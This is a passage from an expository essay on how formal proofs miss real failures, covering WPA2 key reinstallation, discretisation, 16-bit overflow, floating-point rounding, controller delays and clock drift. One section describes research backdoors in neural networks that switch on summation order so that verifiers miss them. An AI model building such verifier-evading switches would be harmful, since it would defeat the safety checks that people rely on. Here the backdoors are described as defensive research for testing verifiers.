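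Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The stream cancels out, so anyone who knows or can guess p₁ can work out p₂ without the key. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, on the stated condition that no number repeats under the same key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists this result and the one for the handshake among the reasons WPA2 had seemed safe. But nobody had proved that the handshake meets the condition the encryption needs.

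### The key reinstallation attack

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that a phone could install the same session key more than once. Radio links lose messages, so a router that receives no confirmation sends message 3 again. A phone that had already installed the key would then reinstall it and reset its packet number to zero, so its next packets would repeat numbers already used with that key. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the confirmation, and it can also happen by accident when radio noise prevents the confirmation from being received.

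The attack lets an attacker read traffic that the encryption should protect, though it doesn't reveal the password or the session key. With some of WPA2's encryption schemes, the attacker can also forge packets. Nearly every device that supported Wi-Fi was vulnerable to some variant of the attack, because the weakness was in the standard.

This is a failure of closure, as with the hot brakes. Suppose one phone has just installed its key and another installed the same key a thousand packets ago. In a model that records only who has which key, the two phones are in the same state, and receiving message 3 again changes nothing because the key is the same. In the real protocol, receiving it again is harmless for the first phone but disastrous for the second. The phones differ in their history, which the protocol stores in a number that the model didn't include.

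The first repairs relied on informal arguments and failed. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the standard's official countermeasure. One route used a power-saving mode, which few people would have expected to matter to encryption. A device in this mode sleeps through changes of the group key and receives the current one when it wakes.

### Adding the missing state

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included the missing parts. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols or for attacks on them.

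| | 2005 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the handshake | one straight run | seven kinds of state machine, with repeated messages and loops |
| Installing a key | absent | an event of its own, which can recur |
| Counters | the group key's sequence number only | packet numbers and the handshake's own counters |
| Reusing a packet number | not expressible | gives the attacker the key |
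| Sleep mode | absent | included |

The rule about reuse deliberately overstates the damage, since in reality repeating a number exposes messages but usually not the key. The model also allows any number of phones, routers and simultaneous sessions.

Tamarin reproduced the key reinstallation attacks without the two repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. With both repairs, it proved that the session and group keys stay secret and that the two sides of the handshake agree on whom they are talking to. The proofs assume that the attacker hasn't obtained the relevant shared secrets, for instance by watching someone type the password. The first repair stops a device from resetting the packet number of a key it is already using, and the secrecy proofs fail without it. The second makes a device delete the group key before it goes to sleep, to stop an attacker from replaying old group messages.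 Cremers and colleagues neither proved such replays impossible nor found one.

Cremers and colleagues also list six modelling assumptions, for example that messages leave a device's queue in the order they entered it. They name further possibilities outside the model, such as mistakes by manufacturers. One such mistake, a flaw called Kr00k, was already known: some Wi-Fi chips went on encrypting and sending messages after the device had disconnected. They point out that Kr00k doesn't contradict their results, because their proof is about the standard and those chips departed from it.

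### Was the first proof wrong?

One could defend the 2005 proof in the same way. The attack never exposes the session key or lets anyone impersonate the phone or the router in the handshake, so what He and colleagues proved about the session key is still true. Green writes that the proof "seems to be correct" and blames the fact that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties*, which also uses Tamarin, examines whether, in each attack, the implementation broke a required property or the required properties were insufficient. For key reinstallation, the problem was mostly that the required properties were insufficient. Users care about the secrecy of their messages, for which secrecy of the key was a proxy, and repeated packet numbers could expose messages even though the key stayed secret.

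That defence doesn't cover the group key. According to Cremers and colleagues, the 2005 model assumed that the group key's sequence number always increases, which is false of devices that follow the standard. This part of the proof therefore rested on a false premise and was not just narrow. The 2005 paper by He and colleagues also invited a broad reading. Its title calls it a "correctness proof", and its abstract says the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". Resending a lost message is one of the simplest such strategies, so a reader could easily have thought that the proof covered it.

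The omission is understandable because packet numbers make the proof much harder. The 2020 analysis needed about seventy intermediate results and roughly two hours of computing. Nearly all of that time went to two of the results, which state that the phone and the router never reuse a packet number. Modellers have good reason to drop a variable that multiplies the cases to check, but that variable may still be important.

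The proofs also did not show what was missing. Vanhoef found the problem while finishing a different paper. He was rereading the OpenBSD operating system's Wi-Fi code when he noticed the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the function ran twice.

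## What does replacing real quantities with discrete ones assume?

After choosing the right state variables, modellers still have to decide which values they can take. The vehicle's distance to the wall varies continuously, but many verification methods explore states one by one and so need a finite number of them. Modellers therefore discretise the distance by dividing its range into cells, such as one-metre intervals, and treating all the distances in a cell as one value.

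A model can also represent quantities more precisely than the machine does. The Lean record `State` stores each distance as a real number with unlimited digits, while the software in a vehicle stores it in 16, 32 or 64 bits. The theorem is therefore about a calculation that the vehicle's computer never carries out.

### Half a metre

Suppose the model rounds every distance to the nearest metre, with halves rounded up. A vehicle 39.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s then has a recorded distance of 40 m, which the braking theorem accepts as enough. It brakes perfectly and reaches the wall at

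√(20² − 2 × 5 × 39.5) = √5 ≈ 2.2 m/s

A vehicle at 40.4 m also has a recorded distance of 40 m, and it stops 40 cm short of the wall. The two vehicles have the same recorded state but different futures, so this is another failure of closure. This time the model includes distance, but the recorded value omits the digits that determine the outcome.

If the available braking distance is s metres too short, the impact speed is √(2bs), where b is the braking rate, whatever the initial speed. Because of the square root, making the cells fifty times finer makes the worst impact only about seven times slower, and a shortfall of 1 cm still gives an impact at about 0.3 m/s.

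### How the error grows

For a general system, let x be the true state and c the centre of the cell that contains it, and suppose that every point in a cell is within r of its centre. Let f be the rule that gives the state one step later, where the length of a step is also a modelling choice. The model calculates f(c), but the true next state is f(x).

How far apart these are depends on how strongly the dynamics stretch distances. Suppose that for any two states x and y

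|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L such that applying f never leaves two points more than L times as far apart as they were. A state x and the centre c of its cell are at most r apart, so f(x) and f(c) are at most Lr apart. But f(c) is rarely the centre of a cell, so the model moves to the nearest centre, which can add up to r to the error. After one step, the model can be off by as much as Lr + r.

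The next step stretches that whole error by up to L and adds another r for rounding. After n steps, the error is at most

r (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ)

If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds r/(1 − L), because the dynamics shrink earlier errors at each step. If L = 1, the sum is (n + 1)r after n steps. If L = 2, it reaches 2,047r after ten steps, so with r equal to one centimetre the error can reach about 20 metres.

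In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a bound of the same form for probabilistic models. If the model's error over one step is at most Δ, its error over n steps from the same starting point is at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), where K is the smaller of the model's and the world's Lipschitz constants. They show that the bound is tight for deterministic, linear dynamics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the result to models learned from data and warns that a planner using such a model may exploit its errors.

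In other systems the bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose the braking vehicle has one-second steps and cells of radius 0.1 (metres for distance, metres per second for speed). An error in speed carries over into distance every second, so L is 2 if we measure the error by the larger of the two components. The vehicle needs four seconds to stop, so the formula gives an error bound of 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 m. Tracking the two components separately gives at most 1.5 m, which is still large for a grid with 20 cm cells. This bound is lower because it takes into account that an error in distance never affects speed.

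### Grids that miss nothing

One remedy is to let a cell have several possible successors, as in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015). Its construction calculates where the centre of a cell goes and draws a box around that point, large enough to hold the successors of every other point in the cell. Every cell that the box touches counts as a possible next state. The abstraction then allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more, which makes it a sound overapproximation. *Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems via Feedback Refinement Relation* (2020) sizes the box with a factor e^(Lτ), where τ is the length of a step and L now limits how much the *rates* of change can differ between nearby states.

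For the vehicle, this means reasoning from the near edge of the cell. A recorded distance of 40 m could really be 39.5 m, so the proof correctly fails for that cell. The first acceptable reading is 41 m, where the true distance is at least 40.5 m. The vehicle therefore stops between 0.5 and 1.5 m short of the wall. Smaller cells reduce this wasted distance, but halving their width doubles the number of values of every variable, so a grid over two variables has four times as many cells and a grid over six has sixty-four times as many.

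The box is large enough only if L is right, and some systems have no finite L. The thrust reversers at Warsaw, for example, stayed locked until each shock absorber carried at least 6,300 kg. Two landings with loads a kilogram apart, on either side of that threshold, would have had quite different braking. No finite L bounds such a jump, so a modeller has to know that the threshold exists and place a cell boundary exactly on it.

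### A stopping distance of two centimetres

The other mismatch can cause much larger errors. Suppose a small controller uses 16-bit whole numbers to compute the stopping distance v²/(2b) in centimetres. At a speed of 2,000 cm/s and a braking rate of 500 cm/s², the answer should be 4,000 cm. But the square of 2,000 is 4,000,000, and 16 bits can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. On such a machine the result typically wraps around, dropping multiples of 65,536 until it fits, which leaves 2,304. Dividing that by 1,000 and rounding down gives a stopping distance of 2 cm.

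The vehicle therefore hits the wall at almost its full 20 m/s. The formula and the theorem about it are both correct, because ℝ has no largest number.

In *ESBMC-Arduino*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) looked for errors like this in programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts. A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. Verification tools for these programs usually assume that whole numbers are unlimited or have a width chosen for convenience, and that inputs can take any value. Many cheap boards use 16-bit arithmetic and a converter that turns sensor readings into whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.

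Their example is an alarm for a water tank. The program multiplies the reading by 100, scales the result to a percentage and sounds the alarm at 80 per cent. With 32-bit numbers, the checker proves that the alarm always sounds when the tank is at least 80 per cent full. With 16-bit numbers, it finds a counterexample at a reading of 898, when the tank is about 88 per cent full. The product, 89,800, wraps to 24,264, so the program computes 23 per cent and the alarm stays silent. No reading could set it off, because the largest 16-bit number corresponds to only 32 per cent.

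### Fifty-four false alarms

Dantas and colleagues told the checker that the machine has 16 bits and looked for overflows in 123 programs from two public collections. The checker reported an overflow in 54 of them (44 per cent), but none was a genuine defect. A typical report concerned a line that subtracts 5 from an input, which overflows if the input is −32,764, but the converter supplying that input cannot produce a negative number. The same 54 programs also failed with 32-bit numbers, which confirms that the unrestricted inputs caused the alarms.

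Dantas and colleagues then restricted every whole-number input to the range 0 to 1,023:

| Verdict on the 123 programs | Inputs unrestricted | Inputs from 0 to 1,023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 32 | 32 |
| Unsafe | 54 | 0 |
| Unknown | 37 | 91 |

All 54 alarms disappeared, but the programs were reclassified as "unknown" rather than "safe" because the checker could not complete a proof for programs with loops in their internal components. A second checker, CBMC, reproduced all 54 overflows in the C code generated from these programs and found none once the inputs were restricted.

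The team found genuine defects only in small programs it had written as tests. The faulty versions failed on the 16-bit boards and passed on the 32-bit one. With readings up to 1,023, a single multiplication overflows 16 bits only if the constant is 33 or more. The team also searched 341 programs in another library and found none that multiplied by a constant of three or more digits. Such defects are therefore possible but rare, at least in these collections, which consist mostly of on-off logic and timers. Programs that convert many analogue measurements might have more of them. The team worked only with models and ran nothing on a physical board.

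The unrestricted check is sound in the usual sense, since it misses no overflow, but it is too imprecise to use, which Dantas and colleagues call "unsound in practice". Restricting the input range could make the check unsound, because a narrower range rules out behaviour by making an assumption about the wiring. The team applied the same range to every whole-number input, though they acknowledge that an input from a wider converter or from a network would need a different one. If one of the 54 programs received its input over a network that can carry −32,764, the alarm about that program would be correct.

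### The order of addition

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of significant digits together with a scale. These rarely overflow, but they round at almost every step, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only even ones just above that. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Hence

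(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Both are 1 in exact arithmetic, and the computer also gets 1 for both with 64-bit numbers. A neural network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, often in an order the programmer does not control. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can vary with how the software merges operations and how the hardware schedules them.

Neural network verifiers typically calculate bounds on a network's output for a whole region of inputs. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that ignoring rounding makes such results unreliable, and found inputs that contradicted the verdicts of two verifiers. Some developers responded by making their tools round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the interval is certain to contain the exact result.

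Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity object in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough, because an interval that contains the exact result may not contain the result that the deployed network computes. For the sum above, a verifier using 64-bit numbers can correctly report that the answer is 1 while the device computes 0. To test verifiers for this, Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. According to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), the condition was a property of the computer, such as the order of summation or the precision, and not of the input.

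Such a backdoor could use a neuron that computes the sum above as a switch, with normal behaviour at 1 and bad behaviour at 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would classify the bad behaviour as unreachable. Testing on a developer's machine might also miss it if that machine adds in a different order. The attack shows that these guarantees can fail, but because somebody has to plant the switch, it doesn't show how often they fail in networks that nobody has tampered with.

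### Tampered and ordinary networks

Murray's experiments on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues bear on that question. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and works on image classifiers, which score each class and choose the one with the highest score. The margin is the winning class's lead over another class. If the margin changes by at most L times the change in the image, no change smaller than ε can overturn a margin greater than Lε. The certifier computes L in exact fractions and certifies an image when every margin is greater than Lε. Its proof assumes that the network also calculates exactly.

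Murray took a network that recognises handwritten digits, added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are one sixteenth apart, so rounding removes finer detail. The network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a second image within the certified distance that the network put in a different class. Murray found 204 and 370 such cases in two other tampered networks, and there may be more, since the search was not exhaustive.

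The same search found nothing in the ordinary versions of the networks. Murray could refute certificates only for specially constructed images and for changes of about two millionths or less, whereas the usual certified distances are between 0.141 and 0.3. So exact arithmetic is a good model of these ordinary networks at 32 bits. The certifier's calculation is no evidence of this, however, because it gives almost the same L and margins for the tampered networks.

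### Adding the rounding to the certificate

Increasing L would not solve the problem. Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as the computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the exact network's L and subtracts two bounds on rounding error, one for the original image and one for every image within ε of it. The certificate holds if

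computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

The method computes the bounds E₁ and E₂ layer by layer, using a standard result about sums of products. For n products, the total rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Tiny numbers need a further small term. For the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, the bound is about 6, so the method would allow any result from −5 to 7, including the 0 that the device computes. For the tampered networks, the bounds become so large that the new certifier certifies nothing at the usual distances.

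For ordinary networks, the cost depends on the task:

| Images certified | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses an extra run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic to find the actual sizes of the rounding errors and intermediate values. CIFAR-10 is affected most because its images are large compared with the permitted change, and rounding error grows with the size of the numbers. Each image takes a few milliseconds, but the method certifies nothing with 16-bit floating-point numbers.

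The bound on a sum holds for any order of addition, which answers the objection of Szász and colleagues as far as order is concerned, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order. The certificate still depends on a model of the machine. It assumes standard rounding and excludes merged operations, hardware-specific routines and low-precision accelerators. Murray even had to avoid running the networks in TensorFlow, a widely used library, because its 32-bit calculations replace extremely small numbers with zero. (A version of the theory covers this, but without a machine-checked proof.)

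Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* presents a solver that rounds its bounds outward on graphics processors, where at least one established verifier does not. The solver gave no wrong answers on nine test problems but settled only two of them within five minutes. Outward rounding protects against errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but not against differences that arise when the deployed network adds numbers in a different order.

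Verifiers can also check the program that runs the network instead of an idealised version of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried eight program verifiers on 912 such tasks. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts. In its best configuration, it got 375 right and 69 wrong, and the rest were inconclusive. Engineers can also force the order of operations to be the same everywhere, but *TAO* reports that this slows the computation and takes engineering effort. Its own protocol accepts any result within a set tolerance of the expected one, which is enough to check that somebody ran the right network but does not show that rounding would not change the network's decision.

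## What does the model of time assume?

Computers divide up time as well as distance. A controller reads its sensors, decides what to do and then waits for its next reading, while the vehicle keeps moving. Suppose the controller looks every 0.1 s and the vehicle approaches the wall at a steady 20 m/s. At one reading it is a hair more than 40 m away, so it doesn't need to brake yet. At the next reading it is only 38 m away. The controller brakes at once, and the vehicle reaches the wall at

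√(20² − 2 × 5 × 38) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s

The braking theorem is not to blame, because its condition of 40 m did not hold when braking began. The fault is in the rule "brake when the distance falls to 40 m", which a controller that looks ten times a second cannot follow exactly. If T is the time between readings, the safe distance is

v²/(2b) + vT = 40 + 2 = 42 m

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, derive a more general version. They start from an event-triggered controller, which takes over at the very instant the car reaches a critical point and therefore has to sense the car's position continuously. They then replace it with a time-triggered controller, which takes over at least every T seconds. If the car can accelerate at a rate A between readings, it needs

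v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

With A = 0 this is the formula above, and with A = 2 m/s² it gives 42.8 m. Event-triggered controllers are easier to prove safe, but time-triggered ones are easier to build, so Prebet and Platzer prove the event-triggered version first and use KeYmaera X to transfer the proof to the time-triggered one. The main extra step is to show that the car cannot pass the critical point within T seconds of the controller allowing it to accelerate.

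Sampling is only one source of delay. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, also list noise filtering, object recognition, data transmission, and slow motors and hydraulics. They write that people often ignore these delays because they add complexity. The vehicle's delays add up, so if processing and the brakes take another 0.2 s, it needs 46 m.

Starting earlier does not always solve the problem. In Larsen and Zimmermann's example, a box travels along a conveyor belt through four stations and spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. A piston has to push it off at the fourth station, and the push comes either 13 or 22 seconds after the controller orders it. Once the box reaches the second station, it is certain to be at the fourth between 20 and 24 seconds later, so an order with the 22-second delay works. But if the box can spend 6 to 10 seconds at each station, it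 might leave the fourth after 18 seconds or not arrive there until 20, so no way of timing the orders is sure to succeed.

Larsen and Zimmermann prove that if any number of orders can be pending at once, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe timing exists. With a limit on pending orders, existing tools can solve the problem, though the computation can take a very long time. For models that move in steps, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that finds all the safe choices for a system without delay, then uses them to find the safe choices for a delay of one step, and so on up to the longest delay.

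### Steps, continuous time and clocks

Most models of time rely on one or more of these simplifications:

| Simplification | What it takes for granted | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes in steps | Nothing important happens between steps | With one-second steps, a vehicle at 20 m/s can be 10 m before a crossing and then 10 m past it, without ever being in it |
| Time is continuous | Two events can be arbitrarily close together | A controller can succeed by acting faster and faster |
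| Reactions are instant | Sensing, computing and acting take no time | The vehicle brakes at 38 m instead of 40 m |
| Clocks are perfect | All clocks run at the same speed and can be read exactly | Tiny differences add up |

Bouyer, Markey and Sankur, in *Robustness in Timed Automata*, give three reasons against modelling time in discrete steps, even for a digital machine, where one step per processor cycle looks natural. The results would hold only for the modelled processor speed, all components would have to move in lockstep, and events in the outside world can occur between cycles.

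Continuous time avoids these problems but allows controllers that nobody could build. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, in *Almost ASAP Semantics*, mention a simple model that forces a controller to act at times 0, ½, 1, 1¼, 2, 2⅛, 3, 3¹⁄₁₆ and so on, in seconds. The gap within each pair of actions is half the previous one, and by the twentieth pair it is about a microsecond. Modellers usually rule out "Zeno" behaviour, which means infinitely many actions in a finite time, but that doesn't exclude this controller because it acts only twice a second.

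The assumption of instant reactions is called the synchrony hypothesis. Its defenders argue that computers are so much faster than their surroundings that their reaction time hardly matters. De Wulf and colleagues accept the assumption as convenient for designers but want proof that it does no harm in the system at hand.

### Timed automata

Much of the research on these problems uses timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. A timed automaton has finitely many locations, such as "idle" and "waiting", and finitely many clocks. A transition between locations can reset clocks to zero and can have a guard, a condition on the clocks such as x ≤ 3.

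Bouyer and colleagues give the example of a computer mouse with one clock, x. Pressing the left button resets x to zero. If x reaches 3 without another press, the mouse reports a single click. Pressing the left button again before then makes a double click, and pressing the right button while x is at most 1 makes a middle click.

The state of a timed automaton consists of its location and the values of all its clocks, so there are infinitely many states. Alur and Dill showed how to group them into finitely many regions. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if their whole-number parts agree and their fractional parts come in the same order. (Values beyond the largest constant in the model need not be distinguished.) The same sequences of transitions are possible from every state in a region, so this grouping loses no information that matters, unlike rounding the vehicle's distance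 to whole metres. Software such as the widely used tool UPPAAL can therefore check every case.

The grouping works because when t seconds pass, every clock goes up by exactly t. Modellers do not write this rule in their models, since it is part of the definition of a timed automaton. The assumption of perfect clocks is therefore even harder to spot than the assumption of instant braking in the Lean example.

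### An error after a thousand cycles

Anuj Puri showed in the late 1990s that a timed automaton can be safe with perfect clocks and unsafe with any clock drift, however small. Kordy, Langerak and Polderman (2010), in *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability*, explain this using an automaton with two clocks, x and y, that moves back and forth between the locations q₁ and q₂. It can leave q₁ only while x ≤ 2, and then resets x. It can leave q₂ only once y ≥ 2, and then resets y. An error occurs if it is in q₂ with x = 0 and y = 2.

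The automaton first enters q₁ with x = 1 and y = 0. Suppose it leaves q₁ as late as possible and q₂ as early as possible:

| Moment | Perfect clocks | y gains 0.001 s on x per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Enters q₁ | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| Leaves q₁ | x = 2, y = 1 | x = 2, y = 1.001 |
| Enters q₂ | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1.001 |
| Leaves q₂ | x = 1, y = 2 | x = 0.999, y = 2 |
| Enters q₁ again | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 0.999, y = 0 |

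With perfect clocks, x is never lower than it was on the previous visit to q₁. The error requires both clocks to be at zero in q₁, so that they reach 2 together, and this never happens. With the drift, x falls by 0.001 in each cycle. After about 1,000 cycles it reaches zero, and the error becomes possible.

Each cycle takes about two seconds, so the error occurs after roughly 33 minutes. If y gains only a millionth of a second per cycle, it occurs after about 23 days. Better clocks can postpone the error but not prevent it, and a short test would miss it.

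Puri models clock drift by letting each clock advance by anything between (1 − ε)t and (1 + ε)t when t seconds pass. He asks which states the automaton can reach for every ε greater than zero. An algorithm can compute this set, and in the example it contains the error. Whether drift matters depends on the design. If the error required y = 3 instead of y = 2, a small enough drift would never cause it, since y is never much above 2 when the automaton resets x.

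### Sound and picture

Kordy and colleagues tested whether this matters for a more realistic system, a protocol that synchronises separate sound and video streams. Bowman and colleagues had checked the protocol with UPPAAL in 1998. Sound packets arrive every 30 ms and video frames ideally every 40 ms. The protocol reports a loss of synchronisation if the picture is more than 15 ms ahead of the sound or more than 150 ms behind it.

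These are the results for loss of synchronisation when both streams start together:

| Video stream | Perfect clocks | Arbitrarily small drift |
|---|---|---|
| A frame exactly every 40 ms | impossible | possible |
| Each frame within 5 ms of its scheduled time | impossible | possible |
| Gaps of 35 to 45 ms between frames | possible | possible |

The protocol keeps a running count of how many milliseconds the picture is ahead of the sound. A clock on the sound side lowers the count by one every millisecond, and each video frame raises it by 40. With perfect clocks and an ideal stream, the count always returns to the same level. If the video clock runs slightly slow, the count drops slightly with every frame. The protocol can hold back a frame that comes too early, but it cannot skip frames or otherwise correct a picture that keeps falling behind. If the clocks differ by 50 parts per million,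 the picture falls 150 ms behind in about 50 minutes. Kordy and colleagues conclude that the protocol can guarantee synchronisation only for playback of limited length, however precise the clocks are.

They chose this protocol because they expected timing to matter in it, so the result is weak evidence of how often drift would overturn a proof in other protocols. Even here, drift changed only 3 of the 30 verdicts, all of them about loss of synchronisation. The other errors depend on clocks that restart with each signal, so drift cannot build up. Allowing for drift also made checking slower, in one case raising the time from about 3 seconds to an hour and a half.

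The tool could not check for deadlocks, which are states with no possible transition. Kordy and colleagues found by hand that drift can cause new deadlocks. For example, a frame may arrive after exactly 45 ms, the latest time allowed, when the receiving clock already reads slightly more than 45. The protocol then has no transition for that frame.

### Widening the timing conditions

In 2005, De Wulf and colleagues proposed a repair that allows the controller to react up to Δ seconds late and widens each of its timing conditions by Δ on both sides, so a ≤ x ≤ b becomes a − Δ ≤ x ≤ b + Δ. They then verify the system again. If the system is still safe for some Δ greater than zero, a sufficiently fast computer with a sufficiently precise clock can run the controller safely.

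In one example, a controller exchanges three signals with a device. The controller sends A once a second. The device replies with B as soon as a second has passed since the previous C, and the controller has to answer with C. The device fails if C comes α seconds or more after A. If reactions are instant, all three signals coincide every second, and verification succeeds for both α = 1 and α = 2.

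Suppose the controller takes 10 ms to answer each B. The next B then comes 10 ms late and the C after it 20 ms late. After a hundred cycles, C is a second behind A, and with α = 1 the device fails. A shorter delay only postpones the failure, so this design is correct only for Δ = 0, which no hardware can achieve. With α = 2, the design is safe for any Δ below a third of a second. The lag levels off at little more than a second because the controller does not send another A until it has sent C.

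De Wulf and colleagues also work out how good the hardware has to be. They assume a very simple program that works in rounds. In each round it reads the clock, checks for new signals, evaluates its conditions and makes at most one transition. If R is the longest time a round can take and P is the time between two ticks of the clock, the condition without drift is

3R + 4P < Δ

The tolerance has to cover four errors:

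- The program widens its own conditions so as not to miss a moment that falls between two rounds, which adds up to R + 2P.
- The clock shows only whole ticks, which adds up to P.
- The recorded time of the last reset can be wrong by up to R + P.
- Up to R may have passed since the program read the clock.

They suggest running the controller on a Lego Mindstorms set, whose rounds can be as short as 6 ms and whose clock ticks every millisecond. It needs a tolerance of more than 3 × 6 + 4 × 1 = 22 ms. If the clock can also drift by a fraction ε, the condition becomes

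(2εM + (3 + ε)R + (4 + 2ε)P) / (1 − ε) < Δ

where M is the longest time that any of the controller's conditions mentions. For M = 2 s and a drift of 1 per cent, the left-hand side is about 63 ms, and most of it comes from the drift. This is still far below 333 ms, so the Lego set is good enough for α = 2.

A controller that is safe for one tolerance is safe for every smaller one, so a faster computer never makes it unsafe. Engineers can therefore use ordinary tools to search for the largest safe tolerance by trial, and then choose the hardware. In other timing problems, such as scheduling, a faster computer does not always help.

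In 2008 De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, in *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, linked this method to Puri's. They proved that, as the errors shrink towards zero, widened conditions and drifting clocks lead to the same reachable states. In the two-clock example, a tolerance lets the automaton leave q₁ slightly late and q₂ slightly early, so x comes back as 1 − 2Δ and the automaton can again eventually reach the error. They also proved that an algorithm can decide whether any positive tolerance is safe. Widening the conditions prevents a verifier from accepting a flawed design like the sound and video protocol, though it does not correct the design.

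### The price of a tolerance

However, the method can reject designs that would work. De Wulf and colleagues call it "over-pessimistic" because it allows for the worst case of every error at once. If the vehicle's controller runs in rounds of 0.1 s with a 1 ms clock, the general condition requires a tolerance of more than 304 ms, in which the vehicle travels 6.1 m. Calculating the delay directly gives 2 m if the controller sends the brake command as soon as it reads its input, or 4 m if it sends the command only at the end of the round.

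The alternative is to model the hardware itself, including its clock and delays, as Karine Altisen and Stavros Tripakis proposed. This can show that a design is safe on a particular machine even if the general method rejects it. But detailed models of hardware become very large, and designers often do not yet know which machine they will use. It seems sensible to try a tolerance first and model the hardware only if the result is too pessimistic.

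Designers can also narrow the conditions that the controller follows. If another component accepts a signal only between 10 and 20 ms, and timing errors are at most 2 ms, the controller can aim for 12 to 18 ms. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) does this for motion planning by making the margin at both ends of each time window as large as possible. Bouyer and colleagues point out that narrowing can also remove necessary behaviour, and they give an automaton that gets stuck if its conditions shrink at all.

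The later *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (Barbot, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2024) treats only some parts of a system as subject to timing error and assumes the others have reliable clocks. A controller can then use an exact condition such as x = 2 where the clock is reliable, while an imagined opponent shifts its other delays by up to δ. The paper shows that finding a controller that works despite these shifts is in the same complexity class as the problem without exact conditions.

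Bendík, Sencan and colleagues (2021), in *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking*, look for a smallest set of timing conditions that still keeps the system safe, then calculate how far each condition can be relaxed. If there is no room to relax them, a slight error in timing could make the system unsafe. This analysis is more informative than the dependency listings for proofs, but it has a similar limit because it covers only conditions that the modeller wrote down. Those conditions do not include the rule that all clocks run at the same speed.

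*Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation* (2026) describes a specification language in which engineers write delays, jitter and drift as separate quantities with explicit bounds. This makes an implicit modelling assumption explicit, so engineers can compare it with measurements. The bounds still have to be right, and there is little formal work on clocks to rely on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far people can trust digital clocks, finds that this work deals almost exclusively with how clocks synchronise over a network, only one part of the chain of hardware and software that gives a program its time.

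## What does leaving out a causal channel assume?

The vehicle's model treats the braking rate b as a constant, so nothing the vehicle does can affect its brakes. In reality, braking heats the brakes, which weakens them. Suppose a shuttle drives up to the wall at 20 m/s again and again, and each stop weakens its brakes by 2 per cent because they have no time to cool. As a precaution, the controller starts braking 45 m from the wall instead of 40 m. The sixth stop takes 44.3 m, so a test of six stops would find nothing wrong. The seventh needs 45.2 m, and the shuttle hits the wall at just over 1 m/s.

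The braking theorem is true of each of these stops if b has the value that the brakes can deliver at the time. The model lacks a causal channel (a route by which one thing can influence another) from braking to heat, and from heat back to b. Adding the brakes' starting temperature to the state isn't enough for the shuttle, because the model must also let each stop raise the temperature.

Leaving out a channel amounts to an isolation assumption, which has two parts:

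- Nothing outside the model affects the modelled variables except through the modelled inputs.
- The system affects nothing that matters except through the modelled outputs.

The model gives the next state as f(x, u), where x is the recorded state and u is the modelled inputs. The first part of the assumption is that adding everything else as a third input, e, would make no difference to the next state, whatever the value of e.

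The shuttle violates both parts, since the heat is an unmodelled output that returns as an unmodelled input. A vehicle with another car close behind it may violate only the second. It brakes hard and stops short of the wall, but the other car runs into it. The theorem is still correct because it is only about d.

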